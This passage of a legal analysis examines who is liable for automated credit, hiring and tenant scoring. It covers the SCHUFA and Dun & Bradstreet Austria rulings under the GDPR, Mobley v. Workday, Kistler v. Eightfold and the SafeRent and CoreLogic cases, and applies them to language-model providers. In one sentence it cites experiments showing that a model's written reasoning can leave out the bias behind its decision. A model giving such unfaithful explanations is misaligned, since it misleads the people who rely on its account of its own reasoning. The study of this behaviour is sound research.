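Data protection authorities have stronger powers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They can order companies to change their practices and, for breaches of people's rights over their data, fine them up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice had to decide whether a company could avoid Article 22 by producing a score and leaving the decision to its customer.

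SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving SCHUFA's information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

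On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument. It read "decision" broadly and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score almost always led to a loan being refused. The Court of Justice did not say how often a third party must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

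The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have owed her no explanation. The same gap exists when an employer buys scores from a recruitment vendor. A court could well find that the employers using pymetrics drew strongly on its recommendations. An American court has asked a similar question, whether an employer delegated its decision to a vendor.

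The ruling concerns automation, and the woman did not have to show discrimination. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In most cases the person can then ask for human review and contest the outcome. The Court did refer to the GDPR's recitals, under which companies should prevent discriminatory effects when they profile people. *SCHUFA* therefore helps an applicant mainly by giving her someone to question, and the answers may support a discrimination claim. British courts may take the ruling into account but need not follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

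### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet would not give her enough information about how it had assessed her. The resulting case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

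The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, nor would a detailed account of every step if she could not follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

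This suggestion suits language models because it does not require anyone to interpret their internal calculations. A vendor can run a matched-CV test and report, for example, that the applicant's score rises from 55 to 68 without the career break. It should repeat the test, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and change several details, since the career break may affect the score only in combination with something else. Asking the model to explain its decision is a poor substitute, because its written reasoning can leave out the bias behind that decision, as experiments by Karvonen and Marks showed.

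In the Austrian case, the Court also considered a national rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. It held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

Such a procedure could have resolved the arguments over Proctorio's study and NEC's training data without publishing either. But the procedure concerns information about a decision on a particular person, and the duty falls on the company responsible for that person's data. A vendor that rents access to a model cannot give a judge training data it has never received.

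### A provider that never scores a named person

In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice held that Article 22 can apply to the company that supplied the score to the bank. In the example of the 600 employers, the model provider is usually one step further up the supply chain, and whether Article 22 applies to it depends on what it does with the applicant's data.

If the provider publishes the model's weights and a vendor runs them on its own machines, the provider never receives the woman's CV. It does not score applicants or process data about her application, so Article 22 does not apply to it, even if it knows that thousands of employers rely on its model for shortlisting.

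Paid access is less clear-cut, because the provider's computers process her CV. For the first vendor, the model produces a score out of 100, which the vendor may pass to the employer unchanged. That resembles SCHUFA's calculation. For the second vendor, the model only lists her strengths and weaknesses, and the vendor's formula turns them into a score. A claimant could argue that the formula draws strongly on the model's answers, but the Court of Justice has not extended its SCHUFA reasoning to an output that reaches the employer only through another company's calculation.

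The larger obstacle is that Article 22 of the GDPR binds controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, rather than processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. SCHUFA was a controller that kept its own records on millions of people and calculated scores for its own business. A model provider that processes CVs only on a vendor's instructions is normally a processor, even though its model produces the score. Recruitment vendors may also be processors for the employers, which limits how far the *SCHUFA* judgment reaches them. Pymetrics was closer to SCHUFA's position in one respect, because it kept applicants' game results and reused them with other employers.

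A claimant might answer that the Court's concern about a gap in protection applies with more force here, since neither the employer nor the vendor can examine the model. The provider would reply that there is no legal gap, only a practical difficulty, because the applicant can still hold the employer to account. The provider probably has the better argument as the law stands. It did not choose to assess this woman, and under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the employer and vendor can explain much of the result by varying her data.

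A provider takes on much of the role SCHUFA had if it sells a CV-scoring service under its own name and decides how the service uses applicants' data. Its role is less clear when a recruiter at a small company pastes ten CVs into a public chatbot, asks which three people to interview, and follows the answer. If the provider keeps the conversation and uses it for its own purposes, it is a controller for that use. But it could still argue strongly that the recruiter alone decided to have the applicants assessed, and the Court of Justice has not yet had to rule on this.

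## Mobley v. Workday: an American claim against the software vendor

In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. Derek Mobley, an American jobseeker, makes a similar argument under discrimination law. He is suing Workday, whose software employers use to receive and sort job applications. A federal court in California has let the case go ahead on the theory that a software vendor can be an employer's agent. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

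### A hundred rejections and one defendant

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his allegations. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and all of them rejected him. He would find a job on a site such as LinkedIn, follow a link to a Workday page on the employer's website and upload his CV. The CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so it pointed to his race, sex and approximate age. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12.55 one morning and was rejected at 1.50. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a role whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

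Mobley sued in February 2023 under the main federal laws on discrimination at work: Title VII, which covers race, sex and other characteristics; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The legal scholar Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that he named no employer. Suing the employers separately would have meant more than 100 cases, each resting on a single rejection. A case against Workday could use all the rejections together, provided that Workday owed him a duty.

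Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), she found that his own experience did not show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging. He filed a fuller complaint, and Workday again asked her to dismiss it. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, compares such a motion to the question "So what?", since the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

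### The July 2024 ruling

All three federal laws bind employers and employment agencies. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and did not let Mobley raise it again. An employment agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself before he reached Workday's pages.

Mobley's other main argument succeeded. All three laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to another company, that company can be liable as an employer. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and Workday said on its website that its software could do this automatically. The rejection at 1.50 am made it plausible that no person had been involved.

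Workday argued that the words "any agent" only make employers liable for what their agents do, and that a wider reading would make the rules on employment agencies redundant. It also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable under Title VII. Lin ruled that Workday had raised these arguments too late, but also rejected them on their merits. She reasoned that employment agencies have different duties, since they must not refuse to refer people for discriminatory reasons but do not themselves hire, promote or dismiss. *Miller* protected individual employees who had limited resources and whose employers could easily correct them, whereas Workday is a large company and nobody had alleged that its customers tightly controlled its tools.

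At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the exclusion to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agency liability, nobody would be liable for it. The employers in her example could still face a disparate impact claim, which does not require intent, but the vendor would not be liable.

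She also limited her ruling to software that takes part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and exclude everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. Neither is the company whose email service the employer uses to send rejections. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

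Mobley lost his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not amount to intending them. He may ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges. Lin also dismissed his claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination under California law, but allowed him to amend it. Mobley had not identified an employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew about the discrimination. Claimants face much the same difficulty under section 112 of Britain's Equality Act.

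### What a hundred rejections can prove

To claim disparate impact, Mobley had to identify a practice, a significant disadvantage for a protected group and a causal link between them. Lin compared his situation to that of 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics who all failed to get jobs with one employer, because Workday was the common factor in his applications. She accepted that customers used different settings, but found it plausible that a common component of the software was responsible.

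The reasoning was enough for a complaint, but it would be weak evidence at trial. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

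(1 − 27/356)^100 ≈ 0.0004,

or about one in 2,700. If Mobley was applying for more competitive jobs and had a 3% chance each time, the probability would be 0.97^100, or about one in 21. Out of the millions of people who apply through Workday, many would have such a run of rejections without any bias. To prove discrimination, he needs to compare the results of many people of different races and ages.

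### Pooling the age claims

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. A collective action includes only people who choose to join, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. This one is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

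Lin defined these words broadly. An applicant would qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, did not recommend the applicant, and either sent that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advert and labels the match strong, good, fair or low. Lin suggested that a "low" label could be enough, and she did not require proof that a recruiter had acted on it. An applicant would not qualify if the software screened them out only under a criterion the employer chose, because Workday would be no different from the spreadsheet.

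Workday objected that employers could turn the AI features on or off, and that the effects might differ from one employer to another. Lin replied that whether the system as a whole disadvantaged people over forty was the same question for everyone in the group. This lets claimants pool small gaps across employers, as in the example of the 600. Members also do not need to show that they were qualified for a job before asking for an injunction, because the harm they allege is having to compete on unequal terms. An injunction against Workday could change the product for all its customers.

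Workday argued that the group was too large to notify because "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period, a figure that is often quoted. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join. The figure counts applications, so one person may account for dozens, and it includes applications that no AI feature had scored.

In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. According to Chang, Workday argued that HiredScore was "a separate product" built on a different platform. Lin rejected this, but left the argument that the algorithms were materially different for a later stage. Workday could exclude a customer by showing that the customer had received no scores or had not used them to screen candidates. Of the two features, Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy,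 and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Fetch is closer to the work of an employment agency than the screening Lin considered in 2024.

### The rulings and evidence of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees can. The California court had sided with applicants in 2017. Workday argued that this decision was no longer good law after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Lin answered that the 2017 decision had not depended on such deference (HR Dive, 2026). She also found persuasive the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants. In July she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately (Law360,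 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

The March ruling also dismissed certain claims under California law. It dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software would disadvantage this applicant. Their new complaint alleged that the tools considered employment gaps and medical leave, which often correlate with illness. On 22 June Lin let the disability and California claims proceed. Fellows (2026) explains in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that she indicated state law may protect applicants who live elsewhere if the conduct originated in Workday's California operations. The woman with the six-year career break could make a similar argument about employment gaps and sex.

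Earlier in June, Lin had ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected it. This makes it harder to get evidence from the company best placed to have it. Workday's contracts also generally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential personal data, except under a court order. A vendor may therefore hold the records of hundreds of employers without having compared the results by race or age. If it has made that comparison through its lawyers, claimants may not be able to see it.

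The plaintiffs, who now include people alleging sex discrimination, asked on 14 September to bring the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday says two different companies built the challenged features and trained them on different data, and recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people in the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the disparities.

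If Workday is right about the expert, the age claim still lacks the statistics it needs. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, and such an analysis may still be possible. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker because most applications fail at any employer, so individual accounts would look alike even if the AI lowered older applicants' chances by several percentage points. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

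### Does an employer control the software it rents?

An appeals court that reviews the agency theory will probably look closely at what makes one party another's agent. Chang's argument starts with Title VII, which does not define "agent". Under *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), undefined words of this kind normally keep the meaning judges have given them in earlier cases. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, describes an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf and under that person's control, where both have agreed to the arrangement.

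An employer that signs a contract and uploads its vacancies has agreed to let Workday act for it, and Workday has agreed to do so. Control is harder to establish, because the employer cannot inspect the rules the software uses to score people. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and it could argue that it is an independent contractor because its customers cannot direct its methods. Chang answers that the legal test is whether the employer has a right of control, even if it rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and overrule them. Similarly, a client can appoint a professional as its agent without being able to dictate that person's judgment.

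This answer is reasonable, but a company that uses an email service can also end the contract and change the settings. The distinction between Workday and an email provider therefore has to come from the task that the employer delegated. Lin also treated the absence of tight control by customers as a reason to hold Workday liable despite *Miller*, although the common law requires some control before there is an agent at all. These positions can be consistent if a customer keeps a right of control that it seldom uses. A stricter appeals court might still decide that renting software does not give a customer the kind of control an agent must accept.

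The agency theory would be less likely to succeed in Britain because, in *Kemeh*, the Court of Appeal took a narrow view of who counts as an agent. The American cases that Lin followed focus more on the function the employer delegated. In *Spirt* (1982), a pension administrator was liable as an agent for using tables that gave men higher payments than women. Lin observed that, on Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that made the same calculation.

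### Where Chang draws the line

Chang proposes that liability should depend on how much weight a vendor's output carries in the decision. The rule would cover a company whose software rejects people before any recruiter sees them, but not one that supplies a database of candidates without scoring or filtering them. When the software only makes recommendations, the vendor would be an agent if recruiters almost never overrule them, but not if recruiters treat them as one input among several.

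Lin's definition of the age collective goes further, because it covers anyone whose poor score reached an employer, whatever the recruiter did next. She chose it at an early stage, and it decides only who may join the case. Chang's test is harder to apply because it would need evidence of how recruiters behave at each employer, which is why Workday says judges would have to consider agency job by job. Vendors' advertising could supply some of that evidence, such as a claim that a product cuts the time recruiters spend on screening.

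Chang excludes companies that publish model weights for anyone to download. An employer that runs such a model on its own machines delegates nothing to the publisher, so the employer alone is responsible.

Chang also uses *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) to show the limit of the rule. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation over false statements that ChatGPT produced about him in answer to a journalist. The journalist recognised within about an hour and a half that they were false, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Chang reads the case as one in which the user chose the prompt, judged the answer and remained the decision-maker. However, the court was deciding a defamation claim and did not consider whether OpenAI was anyone's agent. The case is also a poor comparison for an employer that automatically rejects everyone the model scores below 60, because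 nobody judges the model's answers.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While this case was under way, the federal government turned against disparate impact. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. In April, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability in all contexts and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. In December, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate impact rules under Title VI, a separate law that covers organisations receiving federal money.

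A president cannot repeal disparate impact liability, however, because Congress wrote it into the text of Title VII, and people who have suffered discrimination can sue under the statute themselves. The agency theory rests on the statute's words "any agent" rather than on EEOC guidance, so Chang argues that *Loper Bright* strengthens it by sending judges back to the statute and the common law.

The age claim is more vulnerable because the age discrimination law is less clear about whether it protects applicants, and Lin gave some weight to the EEOC's opinion that it does. If the EEOC changed that opinion, Workday would have a better argument on appeal. Defendants can also cite the Office of Legal Counsel's conclusion, which does not bind the courts, that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional.

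The retreat has probably reduced litigation on claimants' behalf less than it might seem. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI even before the executive order. But it had filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024, and claimants can no longer expect that kind of help. Private cases depend on the lawyers who bring them, and Law360 reports that in January 2026 Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers could handle a class action, saying the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

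### California's definition of an agent

California has written something close to Lin's reasoning into its rules. October 2025 regulations under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act define an agent as any person acting on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly, to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer". The definition, which Chang quotes, covers functions that an automated system carries out in whole or in part.

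The wording helps claimants because it does not mention control, so a vendor would find it harder to defend itself by arguing that its customers cannot direct its software. Under Lin's June 2026 ruling, people in other states may also be able to rely on California law if the conduct began in California, where many software companies and several leading model providers have their headquarters. The vendor must still have acted on the employer's behalf, and the claimant must prove discrimination.

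### Kistler v. Eightfold and the credit-reporting route

In January 2026 another group of applicants sued the recruitment vendor Eightfold AI in a California state court, on grounds that avoid the question of agency. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former head of the EEOC. According to HR Dive, the applicants allege that Eightfold gathered personal information about them from unverified outside sources, without their knowledge or consent, and used it to rank them by "likelihood of success". *Kistler v. Eightfold* relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on companies that compile reports about people for lenders, employers and others, and on a similar California law. The federal law gives people rights such as seeing their file and disputing errors.

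Chang suggests that the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations to recruiters, so it would be harder to call the company an agent. The applicants also do not have to prove bias. Like the woman in *SCHUFA*, they are asking a company that assessed them what it knew about them and how it used that information. If they win, rejected applicants could find out that software had scored them and what information it used, which would help them bring discrimination claims later. But a vendor could comply fully with the credit-reporting laws and still sell a biased product.

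A model provider is an unlikely target for such a claim if it only answers a vendor's prompts. The federal law covers companies that regularly gather or evaluate information about people, so a claimant could argue that scoring a CV is enough. The provider would reply that it returns text to a vendor and is not in the business of supplying reports on anyone. No ruling in *Mobley* or *Kistler* has settled this.

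### When the vendor's product runs on another company's model

The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have not sued a company that supplied a general-purpose model, so any application of the case to such a supplier is an inference. Mobley alleges that Workday's Assessment Connector uses machine learning to learn employers' preferences. Workday's lawyers replied that the tool only connects employers to AI features made by third parties. Lin deferred the dispute, but it shows how a vendor might try to shift responsibility to its own suppliers.

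The table covers different arrangements, applying Lin's question about the software's function and Chang's question about delegation. The last three rows are inferences.

| Arrangement | Does the software help decide who advances? | Has the employer delegated screening to this company? | Is the company likely to be an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet or email service | No | No | No |
| Vendor's scoring or screening product | Yes | Yes | Plausibly, as in *Mobley* |
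| Published weights that the employer runs itself | Yes | No | No |
| Access to a model that a vendor builds into its product | Often | Only to the vendor | Probably not |
| Access to a model that the employer buys and prompts itself | If the employer follows its output | Doubtful | Unsettled |
| Hiring product that the model provider sells to employers | Yes | Yes | Plausibly, as in *Mobley* |

In the example of the 600 employers, the claimant's argument is strongest for the vendor that asks the model for a score out of 100 and passes it on unchanged. The model then does the same job as Candidate Skills Match, and Lin's reason for excluding the spreadsheet does not apply. The argument is weaker for the vendor that feeds the model's list of strengths and weaknesses into its own formula. It is weaker still for the vendor that fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions, because the provider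 did not choose those decisions.

The provider's best defence is that it does not act for the employer. It agreed to answer a vendor's prompts at the same price and on the same terms as for any other customer, and it may not know which employers use the vendor's product. American law recognises subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of its work for someone else. But the vendor would need the employer's authority to delegate the screening, and the provider would need to have agreed to work for the employer. Standard terms for access to a model are unlikely to show either. The words "directly or indirectly" in California's law would help a claimant more, though the provider must still be acting for the employer.

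An employer that buys access to a model and writes its own prompts contracts directly with the provider. The provider would argue that the employer set the criteria and used a general tool, as in *Walters*. A claimant would reply that an employer that automatically rejects people based on the model's score has delegated the decision itself. No court has settled this, and the outcome may depend on whether the provider advertised its model for hiring.

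Even if a court treated a model provider as an agent, the provider would have trouble defending itself. Under Title VII, a defendant can justify a disparate impact by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but a model provider would need the employers' evidence to show this. Judges might therefore keep liability with the vendor and the employer, who know what the work requires.

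The agency theory could still affect providers through their contracts. A vendor that expects to face claims has a reason to ask its model provider for test results, notice of updates and a promise to cover some of its losses. Chang expects contracts to spread the cost of claims between vendors and employers, as they already do for other legal risks. How a vendor and its model provider split that cost will depend on their bargaining power. A small recruitment company that relies on one of a few leading models may have to accept the provider's terms and carry the risk itself.

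## SafeRent and CoreLogic: American tenant screening and the power to change the product

Mobley's federal claims depend on treating Workday as an employer's agent, because the employment laws place their duties on employers and employment agencies. The Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination, makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of characteristics such as race or national origin, and does not list who must comply. Tenants have relied on those words in two suits against the screening company SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The company settled the Massachusetts suit in 2024 and changed its product. It won the Connecticut suit on appeal in February 2026.

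### A score that ignored the housing voucher

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, has a housing voucher, a public subsidy for people on low incomes. It pays about 69% of her rent directly to her landlord. Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, sets out her allegations. A property manager, Metropolitan, rejected her for an apartment because her SafeRent Score was too low. When she offered references, Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more a month in a high-crime area.

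The score runs from 200 to 800. SafeRent calculated it from credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and evictions, weighting each factor by how well it predicted a tenant's performance. The formula ignored vouchers. On a rent of $1,600, Louis would owe about $496 herself, but her score was the same as if she owed all of it. Each landlord chose a minimum score, and SafeRent returned a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions. Landlords could not change the formula and did not know the weights.

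Louis and a second tenant, Monica Douglas, had no figures on SafeRent's results by race. They relied on national credit data from October 2021, when the median credit score was 612 for Black, 661 for Hispanic and 725 for white consumers. Judge Angel Kelley accepted this as enough to start a case, since SafeRent kept its weights secret. SafeRent had not created the inequality behind those scores, but that did not matter because it had chosen to rely on them. A tenant scored by a language model could try the same approach with published tests of the model. The inference would be weaker, because the gaps in credit scores are large and consistently in the same direction, while tests of recent models have given conflicting results about which group the models favour.

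### Why the claim against the vendor went ahead

SafeRent argued that it made no housing decisions. Judge Kelley rejected this argument on 26 July 2023, reasoning that the words "otherwise make unavailable" concern the consequences of an act, whoever commits it. The tenants said SafeRent effectively controlled the decision because it alone controlled the calculation. The Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* records that the federal government had supported the tenants on this point.

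The tenants also sued under Massachusetts law, which prohibits discrimination based on a tenant's source of income, including vouchers. The federal Act does not mention source of income. The state's housing provisions cover only the kinds of people they list, but state law also prohibits aiding or abetting a violation, and Kelley let the state discrimination claims proceed on that basis. She dismissed only the consumer protection claims, because the tenants had not alleged conduct bad enough to count as unfair.

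### What SafeRent agreed to change

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, of which $1.175 million was for the tenants and the cost of running the settlement and up to $1.1 million was for the tenants' lawyers. Kelley approved the agreement on 20 November 2024. SafeRent admitted no fault, and Fortune (2024) quoted its statement that it still believed the scores were lawful but that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive".

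For five years, SafeRent must also limit what it shows landlords about voucher holders. It sells "affordable", "market" and "no-credit" versions of the score. A landlord who uses the affordable version now gets the underlying records without a score or a recommendation. For the other two versions, SafeRent withholds the score unless the landlord certifies that the applicant has no voucher. SafeRent can show a score for a voucher holder only after the National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil rights group) or another organisation acceptable to both sides has found it valid for such tenants.

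Only people whom landlords had turned down in Massachusetts could claim money, but the clauses about the product are not limited to SafeRent's customers in that state. The changes had to start within a year of signing, so they should run until early 2030 at the latest.

The remedy is narrower than the complaint. A Black applicant without a voucher still gets a SafeRent Score. SafeRent may also pass on a voucher holder's ordinary credit score from a company such as FICO, as long as it names the source. The race claim was based on the racial gap in credit scores. A landlord can still reject the same tenant for the same credit history, but without a SafeRent recommendation to do so.

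### CoreLogic: the landlord chose the criteria

Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger apartment in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. In April 2016 the property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal records product, and rejected him. Eight months later she learned that the record behind the rejection was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was eventually withdrawn. WinnResidential let him move in only in June 2017, after she complained to a state commission.

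Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit group, sued CoreLogic, arguing that rejecting people for their criminal records disadvantaged Hispanic and Black applicants. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), decided six days before Kelley's order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled after a trial that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord had made the housing unavailable.

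In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reached the same result for a different reason. It held that the Act excludes no class of defendants, so a vendor can be liable. But a tenant must prove that the vendor directly caused the harm, not just that the vendor could foresee it. Liability stops at the first step after the defendant's conduct. After CoreLogic supplied the software, WinnResidential chose which offences counted and how far back to search, decided who could read the full report, and rejected Mikhail.

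Arroyo replied that CoreLogic could have prevented discriminatory screening by leaving out old records and charges that had not led to a conviction. The judges answered that federal law allowed CoreLogic to report these records, and that holding it liable for not restricting them would go far beyond the first step. She also invoked the "cat's paw" theory, under which someone who steers a decision can be liable if the formal decision-maker merely adopts that person's choice. The judges found that WinnResidential had applied its own policies, although the company had told the state commission that it did not know the details of the rejection because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

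They also dismissed the Fair Housing Center's claim, because an organisation does not gain the right to sue in federal court by spending money to investigate and oppose a defendant. This makes it harder for American groups to do what Global Witness did in the Netherlands, where it tested a company's system and brought the complaint itself.

### Who decides what counts against a tenant

| | SafeRent Score | CrimSAFE |
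|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts against the applicant | SafeRent | The landlord |
| What the landlord can set | Minimum score | Types of offence, severity, years to search |
| What the landlord can see | Score and recommendation, not the weights | The full criminal record, unless it chooses to hide it from staff |
| When the court ruled | Before any evidence, assuming the allegations were true | After a ten-day trial |
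| Outcome for the vendor | Settlement with product changes | Not liable under the Fair Housing Act |

Kelley distinguished the Connecticut trial ruling because it came after a full hearing of evidence about a different product. The facts explain much of the difference in outcome, but the legal tests also differ. Metropolitan chose its own minimum score and sent the rejection, so a strict first-step rule might protect SafeRent too. The tenants' best answer would be the cat's paw theory, since Metropolitan had told Louis that it could not override the result. The Second Circuit's decision does not bind courts in Massachusetts, and the settlement left the question undecided there.

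A general-purpose model could fall on either side of this line, depending on the prompt. If a landlord asks the model to rate each applicant out of 100 as a future tenant, the model supplies the criteria and the landlord cannot see what lowered a score, much as in SafeRent. If the landlord asks it to list evictions in the past five years, the landlord has chosen the criterion, as WinnResidential did, and the model is at fault only if it reads some applicants' records less accurately than others'.

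### One change for every landlord

A court order against WinnResidential could have changed its CrimSAFE settings, but CoreLogic's other customers could have kept theirs. If the judges had accepted Arroyo's argument about limiting the records, CoreLogic would have had to change the reports it sold to all its customers. SafeRent's settlement similarly changes what the company sells to all its customers, so voucher holders do not have to find out which landlords use the score and sue each one.

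A judge might not have been able to impose such broad terms after a trial. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about orders against the federal government, the Supreme Court limited judges to granting the relief that the plaintiffs before them need. A product-wide order is easier to defend in a class action, or when a company cannot correct the product for the plaintiffs alone. The problem did not arise here because SafeRent agreed to the terms. But the agreement binds only SafeRent, so a landlord who wants a score for voucher holders can buy one from a competitor.

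### What an order against a model provider would require

A claimant would first have to connect the provider to the rejection. If a vendor wrote the prompt and a landlord set the minimum score, the provider is at least two steps away from the tenant, and nobody has the sole control that Louis attributed to SafeRent. The argument that the provider could have banned tenant screening resembles the one Arroyo lost. The provider's position would be weaker if the model itself marked down Black applicants, because the model would then be introducing a bias, whereas CoreLogic passed on records that it could lawfully report.

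The court would then have to decide what to order. SafeRent could withhold its score because it knew when it was producing one and what for. A model provider receives text from a vendor and may not know that the answer will decide who gets an apartment. The closest equivalent would be a condition on use requiring vendors that screen tenants to declare it and pass an independent test before the provider gave them access. SafeRent's agreement offers a precedent for both requirements in the landlords' certificates and the validation by an outside organisation.

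An order to remove the bias from the model itself would be harder to write. A judge could require that results for matched applicants differ by no more than, say, one percentage point, but whether the model met that limit would depend on the test prompts. Karvonen and Marks found gaps that appeared only after they added an employer's own text, so a model could pass the court's test and still exceed the limit in use.

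Supervision would be a bigger problem. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), Kelley kept jurisdiction over disputes for five years after SafeRent confirms its changes. Checking SafeRent's compliance is fairly simple, because a voucher holder's report either contains a score or does not. The provider of a general-purpose model might replace it many times in five years, and each version would need new tests, probably by a technical monitor who could examine it before release. The provider could not change copies of a model whose weights it had already published.

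Meta's agreement with the Justice Department on housing adverts shows that a company can work towards a measured result. But Meta could count who saw each advert, whereas a model provider does not know which applicants got apartments and would have to get that information from vendors and landlords. A court could probably supervise a condition on how a model is used, with the help of a monitor, but could hardly supervise a general order to make the model fair.

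### Federal housing rules in 2025 and 2026

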